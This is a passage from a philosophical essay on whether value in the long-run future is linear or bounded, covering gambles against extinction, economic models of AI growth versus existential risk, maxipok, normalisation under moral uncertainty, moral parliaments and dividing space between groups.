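But the two works conflict less than they appear to, because linear views are fussy even if the best uses are much less extreme. In the middle row of the lognormal table, where each standard deviation doubles efficiency, the best uses are only about ten times as good as the average of the rest. Still, only one likely use in 300 is at least half as efficient as the best, and a civilisation with a typical mix of uses achieves a tenth of the best feasible value. In the last row, where each standard deviation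 multiplies efficiency by ten, the best uses are about 450 times as good as the average of the others, which is still not enough for extremity of the best.

One can therefore doubt the thousandfold claim and still expect an ordinary future to miss most of the value on a linear view. However, the evidence about human experience does not settle whether the spread is closer to the first row or the second, and an ordinary future would capture half of the value in one case and a tenth in the other.

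MacAskill's estimates have been low. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that his book *What We Owe the Future* put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it might be. In *Better Futures*, he describes a figure of less than 10% as close to his view. Both are overall estimates that also reflect how likely he thinks people are to aim for what is best.

### Making up for waste with quantity

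A large civilisation can make up for waste with quantity if value has a low ceiling, but not if value is linear. The civilisation described earlier, which uses half of all resources at a hundredth of the best efficiency, produces as much good as 5 × 10^19 star systems used perfectly.

| Curve | Value of this future |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.005 |
| Bounded, halfway to the ceiling at 10^20 systems | 0.29 |
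| Logarithmic | 0.90 |
| Bounded, halfway to the ceiling at one system | just under 1 |

On the last curve, a civilisation that filled the reachable universe could have an efficiency as low as about 3 × 10^−22 and still have a near-best future, provided it produced almost nothing bad.

Quantity makes up for waste only if the ceiling limits total wellbeing. It helps much less on variable-value views, which require high average wellbeing, and on the Saturation View, which requires variety.

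## Models of the choice between a safe good future and a gamble on the best

A civilisation that could settle for a good and stable future might also be able to risk it for something better. Because gambles define the scale of value, a chance p of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a good future of value v only if p is greater than v. If success would bring a lesser future of value V, the gamble is worth pV, and p must exceed v/V. If the good future would last only with probability s, p need only exceed sv/V.

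On the linear view, common-sense utopia has a value of 10^−22, so a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is worth taking if the chance of the best is above one in 10^22. On the bounded curve, the utopia has a value of 0.5, so the chance must exceed 50%. The logarithmic view is closer to the linear one here, giving the utopia a value of 0.014, so a 2% chance of the best justifies a 98% risk of extinction.

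### A utopia twenty times larger

People may reject the linear answer because they cannot imagine 10^22 star systems or think clearly about such tiny probabilities. MacAskill described a case that avoids both difficulties in the online discussion that Tremlett (2025) announced in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. We can either have common-sense utopia for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. MacAskill finds choosing the gamble problematic.

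On a linear view, a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times as large, and otherwise nothing, is better than a sure utopia, because 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the sure utopia counts as 1. On the bounded curve v = 1 − 2^(−n), where n is a utopia's size relative to the sure one, the larger utopia is worth almost exactly 1, so the gamble is worth about 0.1 and the sure utopia 0.5. Because v stays below 1 however large n is, no prize would make a 10% chance better than the sure utopia.

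The case shows that linear value has problems beyond fanaticism. A rule that ignores tiny probabilities would still favor the gamble, because 10% is not tiny. A cautious person on Buchak's theory might square probabilities, which would reduce the gamble's value to 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 and favor the safe future, even though value is still linear.

Refusing the gamble is also compatible with a very fussy view. Suppose value grows without limit as n^0.75. Twenty utopias are then worth about 9.5 times as much as one, so a 10% chance of twenty is slightly worse than one for certain. Yet under the same function, common-sense utopia is worth only about 3 × 10^−17 of the best feasible future. Refusing the gamble implies only that value rises less than tenfold when size rises twentyfold, which doesn't determine how value grows over the next twenty-one orders of magnitude.

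### Better gambles and permissible ones

Someone might also refuse the gamble because losing would kill everyone alive. Even on a linear view, that is a reason to think taking the gamble is wrong, but it does not make the gamble less valuable.

Changing what happens if the gamble fails can separate an objection to killing from a judgement about how value grows with size. Suppose everyone then lives out a full and happy life, but nobody can have children. For a utopia that would have lasted a billion years, this saves only about one life in ten million, so it hardly changes the total. Anyone who finds the gamble much more acceptable in this version was probably objecting to the killing, so her original refusal is weak evidence of how value grows with size.

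The distinction matters for bounded views too. On the bounded curve, a 60% chance of four flourishing star systems is worth 0.56, slightly more than a certain common-sense utopia. Many people who accept that curve would still think it monstrous to take a 40% risk of killing a hundred billion people. But a rule against imposing risks gives little guidance when a government has a fixed budget to spend on either preventing a natural catastrophe or improving the society that survives. Neither choice imposes a new danger on anyone, so the value of the outcomes matters much more.

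### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists have studied a similar gamble in which the prize is a richer world instead of a larger one. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk society should accept in return for faster growth from artificial intelligence.

In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Consumption per person grows by a factor of e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the annual extinction risk. Society should keep running the AI as long as a year of life is worth less than g/δ years of consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption. If g is 10% and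 δ is 1%, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

How long that takes depends on γ, which sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With γ = 2, a rise of 57% is enough, and the risk is 4%. With γ = 3, the risk is 2%. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, even with γ = 1. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration.

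His second model has a single decision and a one-off risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for each of three possible benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

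These figures follow from the same rule as before. When γ = 2, present life has a utility of 6, and utility cannot exceed 7. If the alternative were for consumption to stay at today's level forever, infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would close part of the gap anyway, which halves the maximum justified risk to 7.1%.

Longer lives change the answer because their value is not subject to this limit. In the model, the future is discounted by 2% a year, and half of that discount comes from mortality. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which alone justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%, even if nobody benefits from extra consumption. With much less discounting, Jones finds that the acceptable risk exceeds 90%, partly because the birth rate stays constant, so lower mortality permanently raises population growth.

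The ceiling in Jones's model applies to each person's utility, and social welfare is the sum over everyone, so the low figures for γ = 2 and γ = 3 do not support a low ceiling on the value of the future. A planner can be very cautious about wealth and still value the future in proportion to the number of people in it. Jones points out that if the number of births stays the same, doubling the length of life doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that. By the same arithmetic, filling 10^22 star systems with people no richer than we are would justify almost any risk short of certainty.

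### Later versions of the model

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) extend Jones's analysis and get more extreme results. They compare growth of 30% a year with growth of 1.75%, and discount the future at 3% a year. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is about 45% with γ = 1, 0.28% with γ = 1.5 and 0.001% with γ = 2.

The last figure is about four thousand times lower than Jones's 4.9% for the same γ, mostly because the two models set different consumption levels at which life is no better than death. Jones chose this level to fit the measured value of a year of life, which puts it at a seventh of today's consumption when γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner set it at minimum subsistence, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. Present life would then already have 99.998% of the greatest possible utility, and a year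 of it would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. That is hard to believe, so 0.001% deserves little weight, but it shows that a bounded utility curve can justify almost any level of caution, depending on how close we already are to the ceiling.

Discounting also makes these models less informative about the long-run future. At a discount rate of 3%, a life a thousand years from now counts for less than a trillionth as much as a life today. With γ = 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction in 42 years in return for 30% growth until then. Growiec and Prettner also warn that γ usually describes how people spread their consumption over time, which may have little to do with how much extinction risk humanity should accept. And the decision may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to take risks,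 and who might have no right to take the gamble even if a benevolent planner would.

Besides accepting the risk or giving up the prize, society could make the gamble safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden 2024) adds this option to Jones's first model, along with ordinary growth of 2% when the AI is off. In one case, adding ordinary growth alone shortens the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause for safety work raises the discounted value of the future by up to 3.27% when the utility function curves gently, but lowers it when the function curves more sharply, because the pause delays the benefits. Jones's follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios it considers, even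 if future generations count for nothing.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) also counts only people who are alive now, but concludes that they should often accept large risks. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. Superintelligence might improve medicine enough to keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In that case, launching it would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

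Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so Bostrom also considers a concave curve for years of life, with γ = 0.26. If we treat the two life expectancies as fixed lengths, this lowers the limit only to about 93%. But he sets aside future generations, so his figures aren't evidence for a linear view of the long-run future. They show how attractive a gamble can be when the safe option is death within a few decades, and common-sense utopia need not involve such early deaths.

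### Maximising the chance of an OK outcome

When future generations do count, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) gives survival a much higher priority. The paper defends *maxipok*, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

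Whether a loss counts as drastic depends on whether value is linear or bounded. A common-sense utopia that could never leave the solar system would be an existential catastrophe on a linear view, but probably not on the bounded curve. Two people who both follow maxipok could therefore disagree about whether to prevent such a future or to secure it.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that the rule can recommend the worse of two options. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and count a catastrophe as zero. If an action changes these from P0 and K0 to P1 and K1, it changes expected value by

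(P1 − P0) × K0 + P1 × (K1 − K0).

The first term, the only one maxipok includes, is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain from improving the futures that avoid one.

In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons could kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce diversity, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If K0 is 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05. Someone following maxipok would still choose the world government, even though it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

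The second term would hardly matter if futures fell into two clusters, one near-worthless and one near-best, and nothing we did could move them out of those clusters. This premise, which MacAskill and Assadi call *Dichotomy*, is stronger than the claim that most futures are either very good or very bad, because it also requires that no action could produce many futures in between.

A low ceiling on value would support maxipok. On the bounded curve, every future with at least four flourishing star systems and nothing bad has a value between 0.94 and 1. Suppose a civilisation had settled every reachable star, and the world government reduced its total wellbeing, rather than its value, by 5%. The loss of value would be far too small to measure, and removing the 1% risk would easily justify it. The same holds on the logarithmic view, where losing 5% of the wellbeing lowers value by only about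 0.1%. The example therefore counts against maxipok only if a 5% loss of value is realistic, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

The ceiling cannot be too low either, because then the present world would already be near it and survival would add little. Let value again be 1 − 2^(−n/H), with n and H now counted in common-sense utopias. A single utopia is near-best only if H is at most 0.3. If the utopia contains 10^18 lives and the present world contains 10^10 equally good ones, the present world stays below a tenth of the ceiling only if H is above about 7 × 10^−8. The top of this range is more than four million times the bottom, though MacAskill and Assadi call the range relatively small. The range is narrower if shorter-lived societies must also be near-best. For a utopia that lasts a million years instead of a billion, H can be at most 0.0003.

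Suffering is the bigger difficulty for this defence. If suffering can add up without limit, the bad futures form a long tail instead of a cluster near zero, and reducing the suffering in the worst of them could matter more than preventing extinction. Groups that divide the reachable stars among themselves could also produce any mixture of good and bad.

MacAskill and Assadi consider two defences that do not need a ceiling on value. The first, extremity of the best, suggests that a civilisation either finds the best uses of resources or achieves almost nothing. But a civilisation that put half its resources to the best uses would still achieve an intermediate amount of value. Bostrom suggested the second defence, that any sufficiently good civilisation would gradually approach the best one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controls everything might learn what is best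 and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

Another possible defence of maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. If this were true only of extinction, it would support maximising the chance of survival, a narrower rule than maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi also think that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that whoever first settles a star system might be able to hold it permanently. If so, decisions well short of an existential catastrophe could affect the whole future.

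The best reply to the paper comes from a commenter on *Against Maxipok*, its summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter argues that a few cases where maxipok fails do not refute it, because Bostrom called it a rule of thumb "at best". It should be judged by whether people who follow it choose better than people who follow some other rule. The commenter also proposes a weaker premise, that most arrangements that permanently move us away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value the future could have had. Preventing those arrangements would then count as preventing existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already recommend much of what MacAskill and Assadi want.

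This makes the rule more plausible but also much closer to theirs. The remaining disagreement is about how often we can make a future 20% better or worse without ruining or rescuing it, which the commenter doesn't estimate. Another commenter gives a practical reason to prefer maxipok even so: rival governments might agree not to end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should last forever.

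A third commenter argues that dividing space among a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy, because differences between territories would average out. Suppose each of 10,000 equal territories has an independent 50% chance of being perfect and is otherwise worthless. On a linear view, the total value will almost certainly be between 0.48 and 0.52 of the best possible. But raising each territory's chance by one percentage point would add 0.01 if survival were certain, while reducing extinction risk by one point would add only 0.005. Averaging therefore supports maxipok only if nobody can change the average.

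## Weighing bounded and linear views when unsure which is right

Someone who has considered the arguments for linear and bounded views may well remain unsure which is right. She still has to decide which gambles to take, and whether to spend money on survival or on improving the future. The obvious method is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, she multiplies how good it is on each view by her credence in that view (the probability she gives it), then adds up the results. This requires a common scale, which the views themselves do not provide.

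### The missing common scale

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fixes a view's numbers except for the choice of a zero and a unit. We can therefore say that, on a single view, the step from A to B is twice as large as the step from B to C, but not whether the step from A to B is larger on that view than on another.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, compare a population of four people with an average wellbeing of 50 to one of sixteen people with an average of 25. Average utilitarianism favours the first by 50 to 25, and total utilitarianism favours the second by 400 to 200. If we give each view a credence of one half and take these numbers at face value, the second population is better by 87.5. But multiplying all the average view's numbers by a million preserves its rankings and ratios while making the first population better by about 12.5 million.

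A *normalisation* is a rule for choosing the units. One such rule sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. This is harmless while we consider views one at a time, but if we average the resulting numbers, we assume that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all of them.

### Three views and two plans

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much this assumption matters by giving three utilitarian views a credence of one third each. Two of the views are bounded, and both use joint aggregation. The figures are only illustrative.

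| | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or 0.533, so it is mostly-great. Replacing 0.0001 with the more realistic 10^−22 would make almost no difference. On this scale, the utopia's average value is about 0.8 times the credence in bounded views, so it exceeds 0.5 whenever that credence is above 62.5%.

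Suppose we must choose between two plans. The safe plan has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

| | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
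| Ambitious plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 | −333 |

The ambitious plan seems far worse than extinction only because of the view that has a ceiling and no low floor. Averaged over the other two views, the ambitious plan scores 0.6 and the safe plan 0.41.

### Choosing what the views have in common

Other normalisations hold a different gap constant across views. One uses the gap between the worst and best futures, which is close to a proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart. Another uses the gap between the worst future and extinction.

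*Variance normalisation* measures value on each view in units of that view's standard deviation across possible outcomes, so that value is equally spread out on every view. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend it in *Moral Uncertainty* for views that have no natural unit in common, because they think it gives each view "equal say". A view on which all options are equally good would have no say, since it could never affect a choice. If we plot a view's values as a point, with one dimension for each option, its distance from the nearest view with no say is proportional to its standard deviation. So if equal say means being equally far from having no say, all views must have the same variance.

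Lockhart's rule does badly by this standard. In one of the book's examples, Sophie has 99% credence in a bounded utilitarianism, on which the best an act can be is as good as saving ten billion lives and the worst is as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony. She has 1% credence in a view on which acts are either permissible or absolutely wrong. If the two views have the same range, lying is as bad on the second view as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first. She should then refuse to lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the second view is far below 1%.

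Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest comparing views in pairs. The linear view and the view bounded only above imply the same choice whenever all the options are bad futures, so it is natural to give the worst future the same disvalue on both. The two bounded views likewise agree whenever all the options are good futures, which makes it natural to match their values for the best future. If we keep the bounded views' numbers, we must multiply the linear view's by 10,000. Common-sense utopia is then worth 1 on the linear view, close to its value of 0.8 on the bounded views, and the best future is worth 10,000 on the linear view.

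The next table gives the averages under each rule, rescaled so that extinction is again 0 and the best feasible future is 1. In the variance rows, the best future has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and common-sense utopia and extinction each have a probability of nearly one half.

| What is the same on every view | Common-sense utopia | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
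| Gap from worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Gap from worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Variance, if worst and best are equally rare | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Variance, if worst is 100 times rarer than best | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.38 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The credences are the same in every row, but the value of common-sense utopia varies by a factor of about 2,000. Variance normalisation can favour either plan, depending on how rare the worst future is. Making that future rarer reduces the standard deviation on the view without a low floor, so a 10% chance of it counts for more. With these figures, the safe plan becomes better once the worst future is about 30 times rarer than the best. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumptions, this rule slightly favours the safe plan.

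Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the rules in the first three rows because these rules make a view's weight depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better. Someone who kept that future's value at 1 would have had to reduce the linear value of any fixed benefit, such as one flourishing planet, to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it absurd that the linear view would then have become almost irrelevant to choices about such benefits just because the universe turned out to be bigger.

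Variance normalisation has the same problem if we recalculate the spread of value after each discovery. Using a fixed prior distribution over outcomes avoids this, but the result then depends on which prior we choose.

### Why linear views tend to dominate

Moorhouse and MacAskill find variance normalisation and pairwise comparison the most plausible approaches, and conclude that under both, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear view than on either bounded view. In choices between options better than extinction, the linear view therefore has the most influence, and the combined view is fussy.

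*Beyond Existential Risk* considers five normalisations and finds none that makes the best future more valuable on a view with a reasonably low ceiling on value than on a view with no ceiling. One of the five gives a small change to the actual world, such as a stubbed toe, the same value on a linear view as on a concave one. The straight line representing the linear view then touches the concave curve at the actual world and lies above it everywhere else. So no large gain can be worth more on the concave view, although a large loss can be worse.

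The result depends on where the line touches the curve. *Moral Uncertainty* makes this point about average and total utilitarianism. If the two views value changes equally in a world with one person, total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice about population, but if they value changes equally in a world with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism does. Similarly, the hundredth flourishing star system adds only 2^−100 on the bounded curve v = 1 − 2^(−n). If that were worth as much as one system on the linear view, the first system would be worth as much as about 6 × 10^29 systems on the linear view, far more than the 10^22 within reach. But it is hard to see why we should compare the views in a world with 99 flourishing star systems instead of in our own.

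Suppose common-sense utopia has the same value on both views. The best feasible future is worth two utopias on the bounded curve and 10^22 on the linear view. A credence of 2 × 10^−22 in the linear view halves the utopia's share of the best achievable value, from 0.5 to 0.25. A credence of one in a million reduces it to about 10^−16.

Greaves and Ord find the same pattern in population ethics. As the number of possible future people grows, total utilitarianism implies that more and more is at stake in preventing extinction or settling space. Average views, variable-value views and views that count only existing people may imply that these projects aren't worth their cost to the present generation, but what is at stake on those views stays below a fixed limit. Any nonzero credence in total utilitarianism is therefore enough to favour the projects once the possible population is large enough,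 provided that the normalisation doesn't change with population size.

Their numerical examples compare total utilitarianism with a view that counts only people who already exist, assuming that both views give the same value to helping an existing person. In the first example, humanity is expected to last another million years, with seven billion people per century, and the present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. Total utilitarianism favours this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the rival view opposes it, so it outweighs the rival even with about one hundredth of the rival's credence. In the second example, people give up 10% of their quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years and has a tenth of Earth's population, with lives half as good. Here the ratio is 100 million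 to one.

This method also reverses the pattern of variable-value views. Someone who divides her credence between total and average utilitarianism will tend to follow the average view in small populations and the total view in large ones. This is because adding a person whose life is good but below average lowers the average less as the population grows, while the total rises by the same amount at any population size.

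The view that dominates may not be total utilitarianism. Averaging over several critical-level views is equivalent to holding one view whose critical level is their average, weighted by credence. For example, 40% credence in total utilitarianism and 10% in a view with critical level c are equivalent to 50% in a view with critical level c/5. If the extra lives would fall below that average level, creating them is bad on the combined view, and creating more of them is worse.

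Bad futures can also gain extra weight. In the three-view example, when we compare the views in pairs, the worst future is equally bad on the linear view and the view bounded only above, but only the linear view gives the best future comparable importance. On average, the worst future is then about twice as bad as the best is good. The combined view is close to a linear view that gives suffering double weight, and extinction is better on it than a gamble between the best and worst futures if the chance of the worst is above one third.

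### Control by ever more extreme views

If linear views should dominate because they have higher stakes, then a view with even higher stakes should dominate linear ones. Suppose value grew with the square of the number of star systems, and one system had the same value as on the linear view. The best feasible future would then be worth 10^44 units instead of 10^22, so this view would dominate unless our credence in it were about 10^22 times lower than our credence in the linear view. Few people take such a view seriously, but it is not clear that they should be that confident it is false. It is also fussier than the linear view, because half of the reachable stars would yield only a quarter of the best value.

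*Beyond Existential Risk* raises a similar objection about the efficiency of different uses of resources. Suppose the best uses are probably ten times as valuable as typical ones, but might be a thousand times as valuable. If typical uses have the same value on both hypotheses, the second dominates the expected value unless it is at least a hundred times less likely. But then a hypothesis that the best uses are 100,000 times as valuable should dominate the second, and a hypothesis that they are ten billion times as valuable should dominate that. It seems unreasonable to make each hypothesis so much less likely than the last, so the expected value of the best use has no limit, as in the St Petersburg game. The paper concludes that normalisations of this kind probably give too much weight to views with extreme upsides.

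The most extreme views hold that some acts are infinitely wrong. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Doug, who could save ten people by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is nearly certain that he should lie, but has a little credence in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely" means infinitely, even this small credence gives lying an expected value of minus infinity, which outweighs everything else. But Doug should also have some credence in a view on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, so not lying has an expected value of minus infinity too. If he also has some credence in views on which each option is infinitely right, neither option has a defined expected value.

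The book replies that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, for instance if there is a small chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves it for facts will probably also solve it for uncertainty about which view of value is right. The standard solution for factual uncertainty is a ceiling on value, but this does not carry over easily. Someone who adopts a bounded view to avoid fanaticism becomes fanatical again if she gives any credence to a linear view and gives both views the same small unit. She could prevent this by limiting how much can be at stake on any view, as the rule that sets extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 does for good futures. But that rule is open to the cosmology objection.

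Greaves and Ord accept that some results of this kind are a reason to doubt the whole method. If the average gives any weight to total utilitarianism, a large enough population with lives barely above the average critical level will outrank any population of excellent lives. They compare this to *Pascal's mugging*, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises any finite reward you name. However unlikely he is to deliver, you can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet is worthwhile in expectation.

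They think their examples about extinction and space settlement are more like home insurance, which is sensible even if the chance of ever claiming on it is well under 1%. They argue that an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in total or critical-level views, because every rival theory has serious problems. This is a good reason to give linear views much more weight than their credence alone would justify. However, it does not show how low a view's credence must be before we can ignore it. Ignoring views below some threshold of credence would exclude the square view, but any exact threshold would be as arbitrary as one for ignoring small probabilities of outcomes.

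### Moral parliaments and other methods without a common scale

The simplest way to avoid a common scale is to follow the view with the highest credence. In the three-view example, all three views are tied, but if we count the two bounded views as variants of one view, it has a credence of two thirds and the safe plan wins. The answer depends on how we divide views into types, which is one of Greaves and Ord's objections to this method. They also point out that if someone's highest credence in any view is 10%, the method might lead her to choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse.

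The *Borda rule*, which comes from voting theory, uses only each view's ranking of the options. An option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it, and we weight the scores by our credence in each view. If the options are the two plans and certain extinction, the safe plan wins easily because it comes first on both bounded views and second on the linear one. *Moral Uncertainty* recommends this rule only for views that only rank the options, because otherwise it discards information about how much better one option is than another.

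In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose that we imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and do what the parliament would decide. They prefer *proportional chances voting*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A majority then cannot simply ignore a minority, and all delegates have a reason to look for compromises.

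If the delegates in the three-view example vote for their favourite plans, the safe plan has a two-thirds chance of winning and the ambitious plan has a one-third chance. Suppose someone proposes a compromise with a 30% chance of the best future, a 55% chance of common-sense utopia and a 15% chance of extinction. The table uses each view's original numbers.

| | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
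|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery between the two plans | 0.23 | 0.71 | −333 |
| Compromise | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

All the delegates prefer the compromise, so the parliament should adopt it. We never have to compare numbers in different columns. Compared with the ambitious plan, the compromise gives up more than half the chance of the best future but removes any chance of the worst. If the original two plans are the only options, no compromise is possible, and the parliament leaves the decision to the lottery.

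Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace voting with bargaining. In the standard Nash solution, delegates choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. Multiplying one view's numbers by a million makes every product a million times larger, so the choice stays the same. But the choice depends on what happens if bargaining fails. Delegates who prefer the safe plan will concede more if failure means a one-third chance of the ambitious plan than if it means the safe plan goes ahead.

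Philanthropists can also divide their money between views, as Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Someone who gives equal credence to the three views could spend two thirds of her budget on safety and one third on reaching the best futures. Dividing resources works well for star systems, because four good ones are enough for a near-best future on the bounded curve, which leaves almost all the rest for the linear view. It does not work for indivisible choices, such as whether humanity should accept a particular risk of extinction.

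Methods like these keep linear views from dominating automatically, but they are ways of choosing between options and don't give common-sense utopia a single value. Whether an ordinary good future captures most of what matters therefore still depends on which view you take.

### Influence in larger worlds than ours

Bargaining also suggests a reason to give linear views less influence than their credence. Suppose that before anyone knows the laws of physics, the universe is equally likely to have 10^22 or 10^30 star systems available. A linear and a bounded delegate each start with half the influence in both cases. The linear delegate offers to give up all her influence in the smaller universe for an extra 1% in the larger one. She would lose control of 5 × 10^21 systems and gain control of 10^28. The bounded delegate cares about both cases equally, so he accepts, giving up 1% in the larger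 universe for 50% in the smaller one. If we then find ourselves in the smaller universe, we should act entirely on the bounded view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this idea as a way to resist their conclusion that linear views have more at stake. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai describes the same reasoning but adds that a total utilitarian might reject it. One obvious reason is that nobody ever made the deal, and a person with linear values who already knows she lives in the smaller universe gains nothing there by acting as if she had made it.

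We also cannot be sure that our universe is the smaller one. Even a one-in-a-million chance that physics allows 10^30 star systems is worth 10^24 systems in expectation, a hundred times as many as we think we can reach. The linear delegate would therefore keep her influence over actions that matter mainly if the universe is that large. She might use it to support research into physics or a search for infinite value. She would still consider common-sense utopia almost worthless compared with success.

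The same idea affects variance normalisation. Suppose the fixed prior gives a one-in-a-million chance to a future with 10^40 flourishing star systems. The standard deviation of linear value is then about 10^37 systems, so filling all 10^22 systems in our universe is worth only about 10^−15 standard deviations. On the view bounded above and below, the gap between extinction and the best future is at least one standard deviation. Under this prior, the linear view therefore has almost no influence on choices in our universe, and common-sense utopia is mostly-great again. Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that variance normalisation favours linear views holds only if the prior gives almost no weight to worlds far larger than ours.

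## Models of dividing space resources among people with different values

Groups with bounded views and groups with linear views can divide space between them, much as an undecided philanthropist can split her budget between the two views. How close each group comes to its best feasible future then depends on both its own values and what the other groups want.

### A satiable group and a linear group

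Suppose two equally strong groups could fight for all 10^22 reachable star systems, with the winner taking everything. One group has a *satiable preference*, which a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost fully. This group values n star systems at 1 − 2^(−n). The other group's valuation is linear, so it values the remaining systems at 1 − n/10^22. Neither group cares what the other does with its share. If they fight, each has an even chance of ending up with a value of 1 or 0, so each has an expected value of 0.5.

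Both groups do better than that under any division that gives the satiable group more than one system but less than half of them. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains:

(0.5 − 2^(−n)) × (0.5 − n/10^22).

At the maximum, a slight increase in n raises the first factor by the same proportion as it lowers the second. Both factors are very close to 0.5 there, so 2^(−n) × ln 2 = 10^−22, and n is about 73. Each group then gets a future within 10^−20 of the best possible by its own standard.

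The balance of power makes little difference to this result. If the satiable group had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning the fight, Nash's solution would still give it about 53 systems, far more than it needs for a near-best future. The deal also doesn't require a ceiling on value. With even odds, a group with the logarithmic curve would get about 2% of the stars, which it would value at 0.92, and the linear group would get the rest, which it would value at 0.98.

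Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* describes a division in which most people, who want a common-sense utopia, get the Milky Way, and a small group of total utilitarians gets all the other galaxies. The utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion.

Bostrom made a related point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the chapter on collaboration, he argued that people may find it easier than expected to agree on equitable outcomes, because they benefit less from extra resources the more they already have. He added that this effect might be weaker in future, for example if people could use resources to gain more time, rather than for entertainments they have no time to enjoy.

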